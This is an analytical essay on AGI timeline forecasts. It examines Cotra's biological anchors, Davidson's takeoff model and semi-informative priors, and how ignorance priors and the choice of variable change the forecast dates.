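The result depends on what the modeller keeps fixed. If the 20% mark stays fixed and the gap widens upwards, the training requirement rises and AGI normally comes later. But the public code's rule for setting the lower milestones then makes them easier to reach. If the requirement rises from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and the gap from 4 to 7 OOMs, the compute needed for 5% automation falls from about 4 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Evidence that the hardest tasks are harder than expected would therefore make the first tasks easier in the model and bring forward the surge in investment at wake-up.

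The relation between slow takeoff and early AGI need not hold in the real world, because whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate might also make AI less useful to researchers. For example, many tasks might depend on data that developers can't easily get. The gap would then be wide, but AI at the 20% mark would speed up research less than the model assumes, so AGI could come later even with the same training requirement.

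### Looking back from 2026

Alexander's retrospective examines which of Cotra's inputs were wrong. It relies on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, which compared the model's growth rates with data from Epoch AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and hardware prices, but they didn't allow for longer training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 30% a year based on image classification, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%.

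The round-number version of Cotra's equation narrowly supports this ranking. In it, physical computation grows by 0.27 OOMs a year and algorithmic efficiency by 0.12, while the measured rates are 0.56 and 0.48. Algorithms therefore account for a little over half of the unexpected growth.

Epoch AI's threefold annual gain is an estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, close to that rate. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another is based on the falling price of open models, so they don't all measure the same thing. Other estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

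Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch AI's numbers. He doesn't mention that Crox, besides updating the growth rates, lowered the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The table shows Crox's dates for full automation with each change.

| | Original growth rates | Updated growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement of 10^36 FLOP | 2040 | Late 2034 |
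| Requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2032 | Late 2028 |

The 2030 date is an average of Crox's central, fast and slow scenarios, which he calculated separately. In the model itself, changing the growth rates alone moves the date by about five years, and lowering the requirement alone moves it by eight. Together, the two changes move it by about eleven years rather than thirteen, because each order of magnitude takes less time when compute grows faster. So the requirement mattered at least as much as the growth rates, contrary to the impression Alexander gives.

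Crox estimated the new requirement rather than measuring it. He judged that AI systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then used Davidson's gap, extended down to 1% automation, to work out how much more compute full automation would take. That gap relies partly on comparisons of brain size, so the brain still affects the updated forecast, although Crox no longer uses Cotra's figure for the requirement.

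Growth rates also interact. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Better algorithms made much of this saving possible, but the most important ones work best at large scale. If this is generally true, slower growth in physical computation would also slow algorithmic progress, and a modeller who changed the two rates separately would underestimate the effect on the forecast.

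### Whether a sensitivity analysis would have caught the error

Astral Codex Ten credits two earlier critics with noticing the problem. One of them, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, argued that Cotra's model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would continue. Nostalgebraist also pointed out that Cotra had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Alexander thinks the objection about Moore's law was wrong, but he agrees with nostalgebraist that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

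Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had entered the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress as single values instead of distributions. This made the forecast too confident. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected, though he had two more years of data. Alexander suggests that if Cotra had used distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis could have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial.

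That depends on how wide the distributions would have been. Cotra cited a 16-month halving time for image classifiers, which she lengthened to two to three years. She also cited an older study of six fields, whose results Paul Christiano summarised as halving times of 13 to 36 months. The next table shows what the round-number equation gives for these values, with a requirement of 10^33 FLOP.

| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | Year in which 10^33 FLOP comes within reach |
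|---|---|
| 36 months | 2041 |
| 30 months | 2040 |
| 24 months | 2038 |
| 16 months | 2036 |
| 13 months | 2034 |
| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 2030 |

Varying the input across Cotra's own range changes the date by only three years. Even the full range of the evidence she cited does not include the rate later measured for language models. A sensitivity analysis would have shown that the input mattered, and she might then have spent more time on it. But it could not have shown that the right value lay outside her range. To find that out, she would have needed to question the bridging assumption that progress on image classifiers is a good guide to progress on much harder tasks.

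### What hindsight can't yet test

Alexander points out that the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same forecast as the whole mixture. The medians are consistent with this. They are 3 × 10^34 FLOP for that anchor and 10^35 for the mixture, a difference of half an OOM, or about 1.3 years at Cotra's growth rate. But the medium-horizon anchor still relies on the analogy with the brain because it uses Carlsmith's estimate, and a tenfold error in that estimate would move the date by nearly five years.

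He claims that the difference between horizons hardly matters when developers have to cross twelve orders of magnitude. This is less convincing, because the short and long horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude.

The comparison so far tests only some of the inputs. Researchers can measure how quickly compute and algorithms improved between 2020 and 2025, but they can't measure the training requirement for a system that doesn't exist. Among the inputs that anyone can check, the estimate of algorithmic progress has the largest error, but the error in the training requirement could be larger.

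When Alexander says that 2030 matches current expectations, he is comparing one forecast with others. Those forecasts may use the same growth data or have shifted with opinion in the field, so their agreement doesn't show that the corrected model is right. If AGI arrived in 2030 after steady growth of 10.7-fold a year, the largest training runs would have reached about 10^33 effective FLOP. Cotra's median requirement would then have been about two OOMs too high, which at that rate would shift the forecast by only two years. If the same growth continued until 2038 without producing AGI, the runs would have passed even the evolution anchor, and critics who doubted that more compute was enough would have a much stronger case.

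Until AGI is built, evidence about how much compute it requires can only push estimates up. Each generation of models that falls short of AGI makes requirements below its own effective compute less plausible, provided that developers have used the compute well. By 2026 this had cast doubt on values up to about 10^29 FLOP, the lowest five of the seventeen orders of magnitude that the biological estimates cover.

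## Replacing the training requirement by ignorance

A forecaster who distrusts comparisons with brains and evolution could decline to estimate the training requirement and treat all its possible values alike. This would mean using an ignorance prior, a probability distribution held before looking at the evidence and meant to express no information about a quantity beyond its possible range. If such a prior worked here, it would give a date for AGI that did not depend on biology, and comparing that date with Cotra's would show how much her analogies contribute to her forecast.

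### The principle of indifference

Ignorance priors rely on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle works well for dice because, as Norton explains in *Problems for Probability*, people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously, so physical facts justify the equal probabilities. It also works for a question Buffon asked in the eighteenth century about how often a dropped needle would cross one of the parallel lines on a floor. If the lines are two needle lengths apart, treating all positions and angles as equally likely gives 1/π, or about 32%, and experiments have agreed closely.

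The principle can give incompatible answers when no physical symmetry determines which cases are equally likely. In the chapter "Indifference" of *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's edge is no longer than 1 cm is 1/2. But each side has an area of up to 4 cm², and a cube with a 1 cm edge has sides of 1 cm², so if all areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If all volumes, which go up to 8 cm³, are equally likely, it is 1/8. Someone who knows nothing about the length knows nothing about the area or volume either, so the principle supports all three answers.

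The training requirement has the same problem. A forecaster can express it in FLOP, as the logarithm of FLOP, as a number of parameters, or as the year in which developers reach it. This choice of variable is called a parameterization. Treating all values of one variable as equally likely usually means treating some values of the others as more likely than the rest.

Philosophers disagree about what such paradoxes prove. Van Fraassen considers it settled that logic alone can't determine initial probabilities. In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) interpret one famous case as proof that relabelling the same events can change the probabilities the principle gives them. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* argues that the principle's validity is undecided because nobody has proved whether consistent rules for relating the different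 descriptions exist. Until somebody finds such rules, a forecaster has to choose a variable for other reasons.

### Proposed remedies

The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed looking at what a problem leaves unspecified. *What makes a probability question well-defined* illustrates this with a puzzle about a line drawn at random across a circle. The puzzle doesn't give the circle's size or position, so its answer, if it has one, can't depend on either.

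The same reasoning suggests a prior for the training requirement. It makes no difference whether forecasters count computation in FLOP or in trillions of FLOP, so the prior should keep its form when every value is multiplied by a constant. Only the log-uniform distribution does this. It makes every order of magnitude equally likely:

probability of a value between a and b = (log b − log a) ÷ (log maximum − log minimum)

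Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm resolves the cube paradox if the range excludes zero. For cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, the chance that an edge is no longer than 2 cm is log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63%. The chance that a face has an area of at most 4 cm², in a range from 1 to 9 cm², is log 4 ÷ log 9, which is also 63%. The results match because squaring a number doubles its logarithm, which doubles both the top and bottom of the fraction.

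Many conversions in AI forecasting are power laws too. Under Chinchilla scaling, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a log-uniform prior over parameters gives a log-uniform prior over FLOP. The same holds for Cotra's formula, in which the training requirement grows as the 1.8th power of the number of parameters when α is 0.8.

The method fails when a conversion involves addition. Van Fraassen gives the example of a glass holding 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. A log-uniform prior for water's share of the total gives a 27% chance that the glass holds at least 5 cc of water, while a log-uniform prior for the ratio of wine to water gives 50%. Jaynes himself accepted that this problem remained ambiguous. A forecaster could meet the same problem with compute. Suppose the final training run takes between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, and developers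 also need 10^30 FLOP for experiments (an invented figure). A log-uniform prior for the training run gives a 41% chance that the total is below 10^31 FLOP, while a log-uniform prior for the total gives 9%.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys instead derived the prior from the experiment that will produce the data. His rule gives more weight to values that the data could distinguish sharply from their neighbours, and its results are consistent whichever variable one uses. But it needs a description of the experiment, and different experiments can give different priors for the same quantity. Suppose the unknown is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The rule gives a usable prior if the number of attempts is fixed. If people keep trying until they succeed, which is closer to the case of AGI, the rule puts so much weight near zero that the total is infinite, and a record of only failures doesn't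 produce a forecast.

A forecaster can also use a set of distributions instead of a single one and report the range of results. This reflects the uncertainty about the variable, but the forecaster still has to choose which distributions to include. If the set includes every distribution over the possible range, the chance of AGI next year can be anything from 0 to 100%. Excluding some of them requires knowledge about AI, which an ignorance prior was supposed not to need.

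### The dates that ignorance gives

To see how much the choice of variable matters, suppose that all we know about the requirement is that it lies between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, the range of the biological estimates. The largest training run in mid-2020, for GPT-3, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Assume that effective compute grows at a constant rate from there and that AGI arrives as soon as the largest run reaches the requirement. (The dates and probabilities in this part are calculations from these assumptions.)

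If the logarithm of the training requirement is uniformly distributed, the median is 10^32.5 FLOP, nine orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. If the requirement itself is uniformly distributed, the median is 5 × 10^40 FLOP, because nine-tenths of the range lies between 10^40 and 10^41. The two growth rates below are the 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual increases used earlier.

| Growth in effective compute | Median date, logarithm uniform | Median date, FLOP uniform |
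|---|---|---|
| 0.56 OOMs a year | 2037 | 2051 |
| 1.03 OOMs a year | 2029 | 2037 |

So the choice of variable moves the date by 8 to 14 years. Few forecasters would accept the uniform distribution over FLOP, since it implies a 90% chance that AGI needs more than 10^40 FLOP. But anyone who rejects it for that reason is using a belief about AI to choose the prior.

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows at a steady rate, a uniform prior over the year of arrival gives the same result as the log-uniform prior. If growth slows from 1.03 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year after 2029, the largest runs reach 10^41 FLOP in 2049. The median arrival date is then 2035 under the uniform prior over years, but still 2029 under the log-uniform prior.

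Suppose that 2026 ends without AGI. At the faster growth rate, the largest runs will have reached about 1.5 × 10^30 effective FLOP. (This is above the earlier figure of 10^29 for 2026 because the calculation starts from 3 × 10^23 FLOP and covers the whole year.) Ruling out training requirements below 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP leaves 10.8 OOMs, of which developers will cross 1.03 in 2027. The log-uniform prior gives about a 10% chance of AGI in 2027, while the uniform distribution over FLOP gives about one in seven billion.

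The upper end of the range affects the result a great deal, but the lower end no longer affects it at all because compute has already passed that level.

| Upper end of the range | Where the figure comes from | Chance of AGI in 2027 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 FLOP | Davidson's best guess, treated as a ceiling | 18% | 2029 |
| 10^41 FLOP | Cotra's evolution anchor | 10% | 2032 |
| 10^45 FLOP | Erdil's energy budget for evolution | 7% | 2034 |
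| 10^60 FLOP | Simulating every atom | 3% | 2041 |

Cotra left a 10% chance that the requirement is above the evolution anchor. Doing the same here lowers the chance for 2027 from about 10% to 8%.

The log-uniform distribution needs an upper end, because without one its total is infinite and it gives no definite probabilities. Invariance under a change of unit can't supply that upper end. The figure used here, 10^41 FLOP, comes from Cotra's count of nematodes, so the ignorance prior removes the brain from the calculation but still relies on evolution. It also makes the result more sensitive to the evolution anchor. Moving that anchor from 10^41 to 10^45 FLOP would hardly change the median in Cotra's mixture, but here it delays the median date by two years.

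Assuming ignorance about the training requirement can also make the forecast earlier. The log-uniform median of 10^32.5 FLOP is 2.5 orders of magnitude below Cotra's median of 10^35, so replacing her distribution moves the forecast for AGI two to five years earlier. Astral Codex Ten criticises people who treat the weaknesses of a forecast as a reason to expect nothing unusual, since an uncertain forecast can be wrong in either direction.

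### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) presents a prior that needs no upper end. He asks what someone should believe in 2021 after going into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns how much research and computing went into AI and that nobody has built AGI, but nothing else about what AI can do. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes the basic model as a sequence of trials in which each calendar year is an attempt to build AGI with the same unknown probability of success.

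Laplace's rule of succession, the traditional way to handle an unknown probability, starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. With one trial per year, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, which gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejects this because the rule would also have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% in the first ten. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month. The answer therefore depends on how one divides up time, much as the answer in the cube factory depends on whether one uses length or volume. The prior that Jeffreys's rule gives for a fixed number of trials lowers the forecast for 2036 from 20% to 11%.

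Davidson replaces the initial 50% with a first-trial probability, 1/N, chosen from evidence. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 ÷ (N + n/v)

where v, the number of "virtual successes", determines how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. Davidson usually sets v to 1, which means that success is as likely as not within the first N − 1 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/364, and the chance by 2036 is about 4%.

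| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% |

The other inputs matter less. Halving v lowers the central figure from 4.2% to 3.6%, and starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises it to 4.8%. Davidson considers 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then, so even this start date depends on a comparison with the brain.

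### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson bases the first-trial probability on four reference classes, or groups of cases that AGI might belong to.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
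| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the ambitious technologies, Davidson lists 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, and he tries to correct for this in his conservative estimate. To set the limit for transformative technologies, he assumes that history contains two comparable events. His figure for mathematics comes from AI Impacts data on how long conjectures remain open. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

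The first-trial probability is therefore an analogical input. Its source quantity is how often other projects have succeeded, and its bridging assumption is that AGI is about as hard to achieve as those projects' goals were. The probability also passes the counterfactual test, because if the 11 successes had taken a median of 750 years, Davidson would presumably have chosen a much lower value.

A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should then apply to other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson uses this kind of check himself, arguing that if researchers are working on ten transformative technologies, a first-trial probability well above 1/100 would imply implausibly many breakthroughs each decade. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects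 more fundamentally that AI research had no clear "first trial" that could have a sensible probability.

The objection is historically correct, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tests how much this matters with models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. He keeps the chance of success within the first hundred years the same and doesn't assume how many achievements remain. The forecast for 2036 then rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. So the result depends little on the unrealistic first trial and much more on the assumed chance of success within a century, which comes from the reference classes.

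### Counting researchers and compute

The amount of research done can vary greatly from year to year, so Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He estimates that research effort in AI grows 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so AI has more trials each year than a typical field. In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the record for compute used for a single system.

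| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall forecast, he gives each kind of trial 30% of the initial weight and the possibility that AGI is impossible the remaining 10%. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. If nobody has built AGI by 2025, the central estimate falls to 4.6%.

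The compute trials again rely mostly on biological estimates. Of their 30 percentage points of weight, 10 go to a version with a 50% chance of AGI by 10^24 FLOP, the computation a brain performs in 30 years. Another 15 go to a version that starts at 10^21 FLOP and has a 50% chance of AGI by 10^41, Cotra's estimate for evolution. The remaining 5 rely instead on progress on ImageNet to compare the value of research with that of compute.

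This model uses evolution's 10^41 FLOP as a median, whereas the log-uniform prior used it as a ceiling. With the same growth in effective compute as before, this change lowers the chance of AGI in 2027 from 10% under the log-uniform prior to about 3% under Davidson's version. The 3% figure comes from applying his formula to the end of 2026 and is not one of his published results.

The two models also differ in how continued failure changes the chance of AGI. In the log-uniform prior, each year without AGI leaves a smaller range to search, so the annual chance rises from 10% in 2027 to 18% in 2032. In Davidson's model, each failed trial is evidence that AGI is hard, so the chance per trial falls. With calendar-year trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance for 2027 is 1/370, or less than 0.3%.

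The right behaviour depends on whether the forecaster knows a point by which developers will almost certainly have succeeded. Davidson recommends the log-uniform prior to anyone who does, because his own distributions have long tails and handle such limits badly. Suppose AGI needs at least 10^20 FLOP, and a forecaster is 90% sure it needs no more than 10^40. To fit this, Davidson's model has to make AGI more likely than not by 10^23 FLOP, or by 10^21 if the forecaster is 95% sure.

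His forecasts of compute are also out of date. In his central case, the cost of the largest run reaches $1 billion by 2036 and computation becomes a hundred times cheaper. Together these increase compute by about 4.3 OOMs from 2020. At the measured growth of 3.6-fold a year, physical compute will have grown by 3.6 OOMs by the end of 2026, so most of the compute trials he expected by 2036 will already have taken place. An updated model would count these trials as failures, but it would also include many more trials before 2036.

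### Whether analogies are avoidable

Davidson's work supports the view that forecasters can't avoid analogies. He came to distrust priors justified by simplicity or symmetry, and recommends basing a prior on a broader reference class wherever possible. Laplace's rule, which uses no reference class, gave AGI a 91% chance within a decade of the field's founding. A log-uniform prior needs an upper bound, which data from existing AI can't provide because no training run has produced AGI. On this view, a forecaster who drops the brain analogy ends up relying on evolution or the history of mathematics, whereas the brain at least performs the tasks in question.

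But needing some analogy doesn't justify any particular one, and some require much weaker bridging assumptions than others. Davidson's main reference class requires assuming only that AGI resembles other ambitious technologies in how long it takes to develop. The brain anchors require assuming that computation in neurons and in chips is comparable to within a few orders of magnitude. The weaker assumption gives a vaguer forecast, from 1% to 18%, which is appropriate if the evidence supports nothing narrower.

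Reference classes are also easier to test. Davidson suggests listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century and checking whether his method would have given them reasonable probabilities. He hadn't done this when he published the report, but historians could do it without waiting for AGI.

A forecaster can also leave the upper end open and state the result conditionally. If 10^36 FLOP is certainly enough, the log-uniform prior gives an 18% chance of AGI in 2027. If it takes 10^41 FLOP to be certain, the chance is 10%. This separates what the growth of compute implies from what the forecaster has to assume about the requirement, though it doesn't produce a single date. Critics can then argue about the upper end directly, using evidence about what AI developers can do with more compute.

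## Rerunning takeoff and growth models without their analogies

The training requirement is only one of the analogical inputs in the Full Takeoff Model. The returns to software research (r), the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) and the effective FLOP gap also come partly from other domains, and a forecaster can treat them as unknown too. (Results below with no named source are illustrative calculations from simplified versions of Davidson's equations.)

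### Returns to software research

Suppose a forecaster knows only that r is no higher than 5. If every value from 0 to 5 is equally likely, there is an 80% chance that r exceeds 1, the threshold above which automated software research speeds itself up. But the forecaster could describe the same relationship with 1/r, the number of times research input must double for efficiency to double once. If every value of 1/r from 0 to 5 is equally likely, the chance that r exceeds 1 is only 20%. A log-uniform distribution from 0.2 to 5 gives 50%, because 1 is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

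Without measurements, we therefore can't tell whether software progress would be self-reinforcing, and the measurements we have help but don't settle the question. The next table compares a range of 0.2 to 5 with the range of 0.4 to 2.1 implied by the language model estimates.

| Range of r | Chance that r exceeds 1, r uniform | Logarithm of r uniform | 1/r uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 5 | 83% | 50% | 17% |
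| 0.4 to 2.1 | 65% | 45% | 26% |

Davidson drew half his values log-uniformly between his "conservative" value and his best guess, and half between his best guess and his "aggressive" value. For r, these three values were 0.8, 1.25 and 5, so r exceeds 1 in 75% of draws. If he had kept the ImageNet estimate of 2.5 as his best guess instead of halving it, r would have exceeded 1 in 90% of draws.

A short burst of progress depends much less on r. If the first doubling of software efficiency after AGI takes a month, an eightfold improvement takes about two months when r is 2.5, four months when it is 0.8 and a year when it is 0.4.

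Such a burst depends more on the length of the first doubling. Davidson argues that this could take a month or less, because software already doubles roughly every year and AGI would increase the labour available for software research more than tenfold. But if researchers duplicate each other's work heavily, with a λ of 0.4, ten times as much labour speeds up research only 2.5 times, and the first doubling takes about five months. He also warns that if AGI needs less than 10^28 FLOP to train, developers may not have enough chips to run the number of copies needed to supply that much labour.

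### Substitution and economic growth

If σ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its median is 0.5, so the median ρ is −1. Automating 75% of tasks then multiplies output by at most 16, compared with 64 under Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5. The middle 80% of the distribution gives upper bounds from about 5 to a million, because the bound rises steeply as σ approaches 1. The bound's average is infinite, so a forecaster can report only its median and other percentiles. If all values of ρ from −5 to 0 are equally likely instead, the median bound falls to 7.

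Even restricting σ to values below 1 relies on an analogy. When σ is 1 or more, the remaining tasks set no upper limit on output, and the main reason to rule this out is that farming and manufacturing shrank as shares of past economies. A uniform distribution for σ from 0 to 2 gives a 50% probability that output has no such limit. The lower bound, a fourfold increase, is more secure because it doesn't depend on σ.

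Substitution also affects how fast the economy grows after full automation. With a capital share of 50%, unlimited AGIs multiply the output of existing capital by 4 if ρ is −0.5, but only by 2 if ρ is −1. Output then grows only as fast as capital, unless technology improves. Suppose that capital is worth three years of today's output, a quarter of output goes into new capital and 5% of capital wears out each year (round numbers chosen for illustration). If M is the multiplier, then

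growth rate = 0.25 × M/3 − 0.05

Growth is about 3% a year with a multiplier of 1, 12% with a multiplier of 2 and 28% with a multiplier of 4. Davidson's ρ therefore produces roughly the tenfold acceleration that defines transformative AI, while reaching it with a ρ of −1 also requires better technology. If σ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, growth has a 39% chance of exceeding 20% a year.

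### The effective FLOP gap

In Davidson's toy model, which leaves out AI's help, growth slows from 0.7 to 0.4 OOMs a year once the largest run's rising share of the world's chips has contributed about 1 OOM. (Davidson describes the share as tripling each year, but the growth rate he gives, 72%, means that it roughly doubles.)

The table compares this model with three constant growth rates. The *Takeoff speeds report* derives the rate of 0.36 OOMs from Cotra's assumptions. The rate of 1.03 OOMs is the growth measured in recent years. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give the rate of 1.3 OOMs, which includes AI's help and 0.8 OOMs from better algorithms.

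| Gap | Toy model | 0.36 OOMs a year | 1.03 OOMs a year | 1.3 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 1 year | 0.8 years |
| 2 OOMs | 2.9 years | 5.6 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 4 OOMs | 7.5 years | 11 years | 3.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 8 OOMs | 17.5 years | 22 years | 7.8 years | 6.2 years |

The slides also pair extreme values. Closing a gap of 1 OOM at 2 OOMs a year takes half a year, and closing a gap of 8 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year takes 16 years.

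A forecaster who treats the gap as unknown must again choose which variable to give a uniform distribution. If every number of OOMs from 1 to 8 is equally likely, the median gap is 4.5 OOMs and takeoff lasts about 9 years in the toy model. If the logarithm of the number of OOMs is uniform, the median is 2.8 OOMs and takeoff lasts about 5 years. If every factor from ten to a hundred million is equally likely, the median is 7.7 OOMs and takeoff lasts about 17 years.

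### Replacing all three together

These inputs interact, because r and σ determine how much AI's help shortens the crossing of the gap. A small model can combine them. Let u be the share of the tasks left to people at the 20% mark that AI has since taken over. It rises evenly from 0 to 1 as effective compute crosses the gap. If AI labour is abundant, automation multiplies research speed by 1/(1 − u)^k, where k = 1/(1 − σ). Diminishing returns partly offset this by making research harder as it gets ahead of the schedule that people alone would have kept. The result is

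takeoff = (T₀ ÷ B) × ln[1 + B × ∫₀¹ e^(Bu) (1 − u)^k du]

T₀ is the takeoff time in the toy model, and B = 2.3 × gap ÷ r, with the gap in orders of magnitude. A higher r makes B smaller, so diminishing returns offset less of AI's help. The formula assumes that all growth in effective compute comes from research with the same r, which is a large simplification.

With Davidson's best guesses, takeoff shortens from 7.5 years to 3.2, a factor of 2.3. His full simulation gives a factor of about 2.5. The agreement is partly luck, since his model treats hardware, software and spending separately. But the formula is close enough to show which inputs matter.

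| Input changed from Davidson's best guess | Values | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| r | 5 to 0.2 | 2.2 to 5.9 years |
| σ | 0.9 to 0 | 1.0 to 5.5 years |
| Gap | 1 to 8 OOMs | 0.4 to 10 years |
| All three | Fastest to slowest | 7 weeks to 17 years |

The gap has the largest effect, partly because it also changes T₀. In the slowest case, AI's help shortens takeoff by only 5%.

The next table shows three ways to represent ignorance about all three inputs, using the same ranges as before. Each takeoff time is calculated by putting the median inputs into the formula, so it only approximates the median of a full simulation.

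| Variables with uniform distributions | Median r | Median σ | Median gap | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r; σ; logarithm of the number of OOMs | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 OOMs | 2 years |
| Logarithm of r; σ; number of OOMs | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 OOMs | 5 years |
| 1/r; ρ; gap as a factor | 0.4 | 0.29 | 7.7 OOMs | 15 years |

A Monte Carlo simulation would turn any of these rows into a smooth distribution with a single median. The choice of variables would largely determine that distribution, even though it would look like a forecast.

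### Combinations that observations rule out

A forecaster can't treat each input as unknown independently of the others, because some combinations contradict what AI can already do. A training requirement of 10^30 FLOP and a gap of 8 orders of magnitude may each be possible, but together they put the 20% mark at 10^22 FLOP, which is less than GPT-3's training compute.

Such contradictions are common. Suppose a forecaster draws the requirement log-uniformly from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP and independently draws a gap uniformly from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude. When Davidson wrote, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so 29% of these draws would have implied that AI could already do 20% of cognitive tasks.

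Davidson redraws such cases, which reduces his median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortens takeoff in the toy model from 7.5 years to just under 6. Anyone who replaces Cotra's distribution with an ignorance prior should redraw the requirement and the gap together, because the prior lacks her correction for the limits of existing AI.

By 2026 the largest runs had reached about 10^29 effective FLOP. If workplace studies showed that AI trained with this much compute still can't readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, that would rule out 56% of the draws. The median gap would fall from 4.5 to 3.7 OOMs, and the median requirement would rise from 10^32.5 to about 10^37 FLOP. Ruling out only the draws with requirements below 10^29 would raise the median requirement to 10^35. Uncertainty about the gap therefore adds another two OOMs to the median requirement.

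If the studies instead showed that AI had just reached the 20% mark, the requirement would have to be between 10^30 and 10^37 FLOP. AGI would then follow in one to eight years if effective compute kept growing at its recent rate. Either result would narrow the forecast more than further research on brain size.

Davidson's cut-offs also need updating. Technical workers in the METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With ρ at −0.5 and abundant AI labour, even a 1.4-fold gain implies that AI does about 11% of the tasks. If AI only matches people's output on each task, the figure is 29%. Davidson redraws cases in which AI already does more than 5% of research and development. If AI researchers benefit as much as the surveyed workers, his rule would discard the cases that most resemble the present. Self-reported productivity is weak evidence, but a rerun in 2026 needs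 a minimum as well as a maximum for what AI can already do.

Forecasters can also check a model against several trends at once. In Davidson's simulations, the median doubling time of software efficiency is 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away and 0.2 years when it is one year away. Software efficiency is estimated to triple each year, so it doubles in about 0.6 years, which would put full automation one to two years away. But at 3% growth, world output doubles every 23 years, close to the median of 21 years that his simulations give a decade before full automation. The most likely explanation is that he set the rate of software progress too low from the start. Forecasters who reran the model to match only the software trend would mistake this error for a sign that AGI is near.

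### Published reruns

Readers can test their own values in the playground described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. I found no published rerun that uses ignorance priors for r, σ and the gap all at once. The closest is John Crox's 2025 update, which varied the gap, the growth rates and the share of AI research tasks that AI systems could do in late 2024, but left r at 1.25.

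| Crox's scenario | Tasks that late-2024 AI could do | Gap from 1% to 100% automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 4.5 OOMs | End of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 OOMs | Late 2028 |
| Slow | 1% | 8 OOMs | About 2036 |

Crox did these calculations mostly in spreadsheets, so they leave out much of the feedback from AI to research.

In the public model, the effect of changing one parameter can depend on which others change with it. Widening the gap from 4 to 7 OOMs with the requirement fixed normally brings AGI sooner. If the user also lowers ρ for research from −0.5 to −1.25 and stops developers from making up for a smaller training run by running the model for longer, takeoff becomes slower and AGI arrives later.

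Replacing every visible input wouldn't remove the assumptions in the code. With a requirement of 10^39 FLOP and a gap of 7 orders of magnitude, the public model gives a takeoff of about 8.6 years. Changing only the rule that sets the compute needed for intermediate levels of automation lengthens the takeoff to 11 years.

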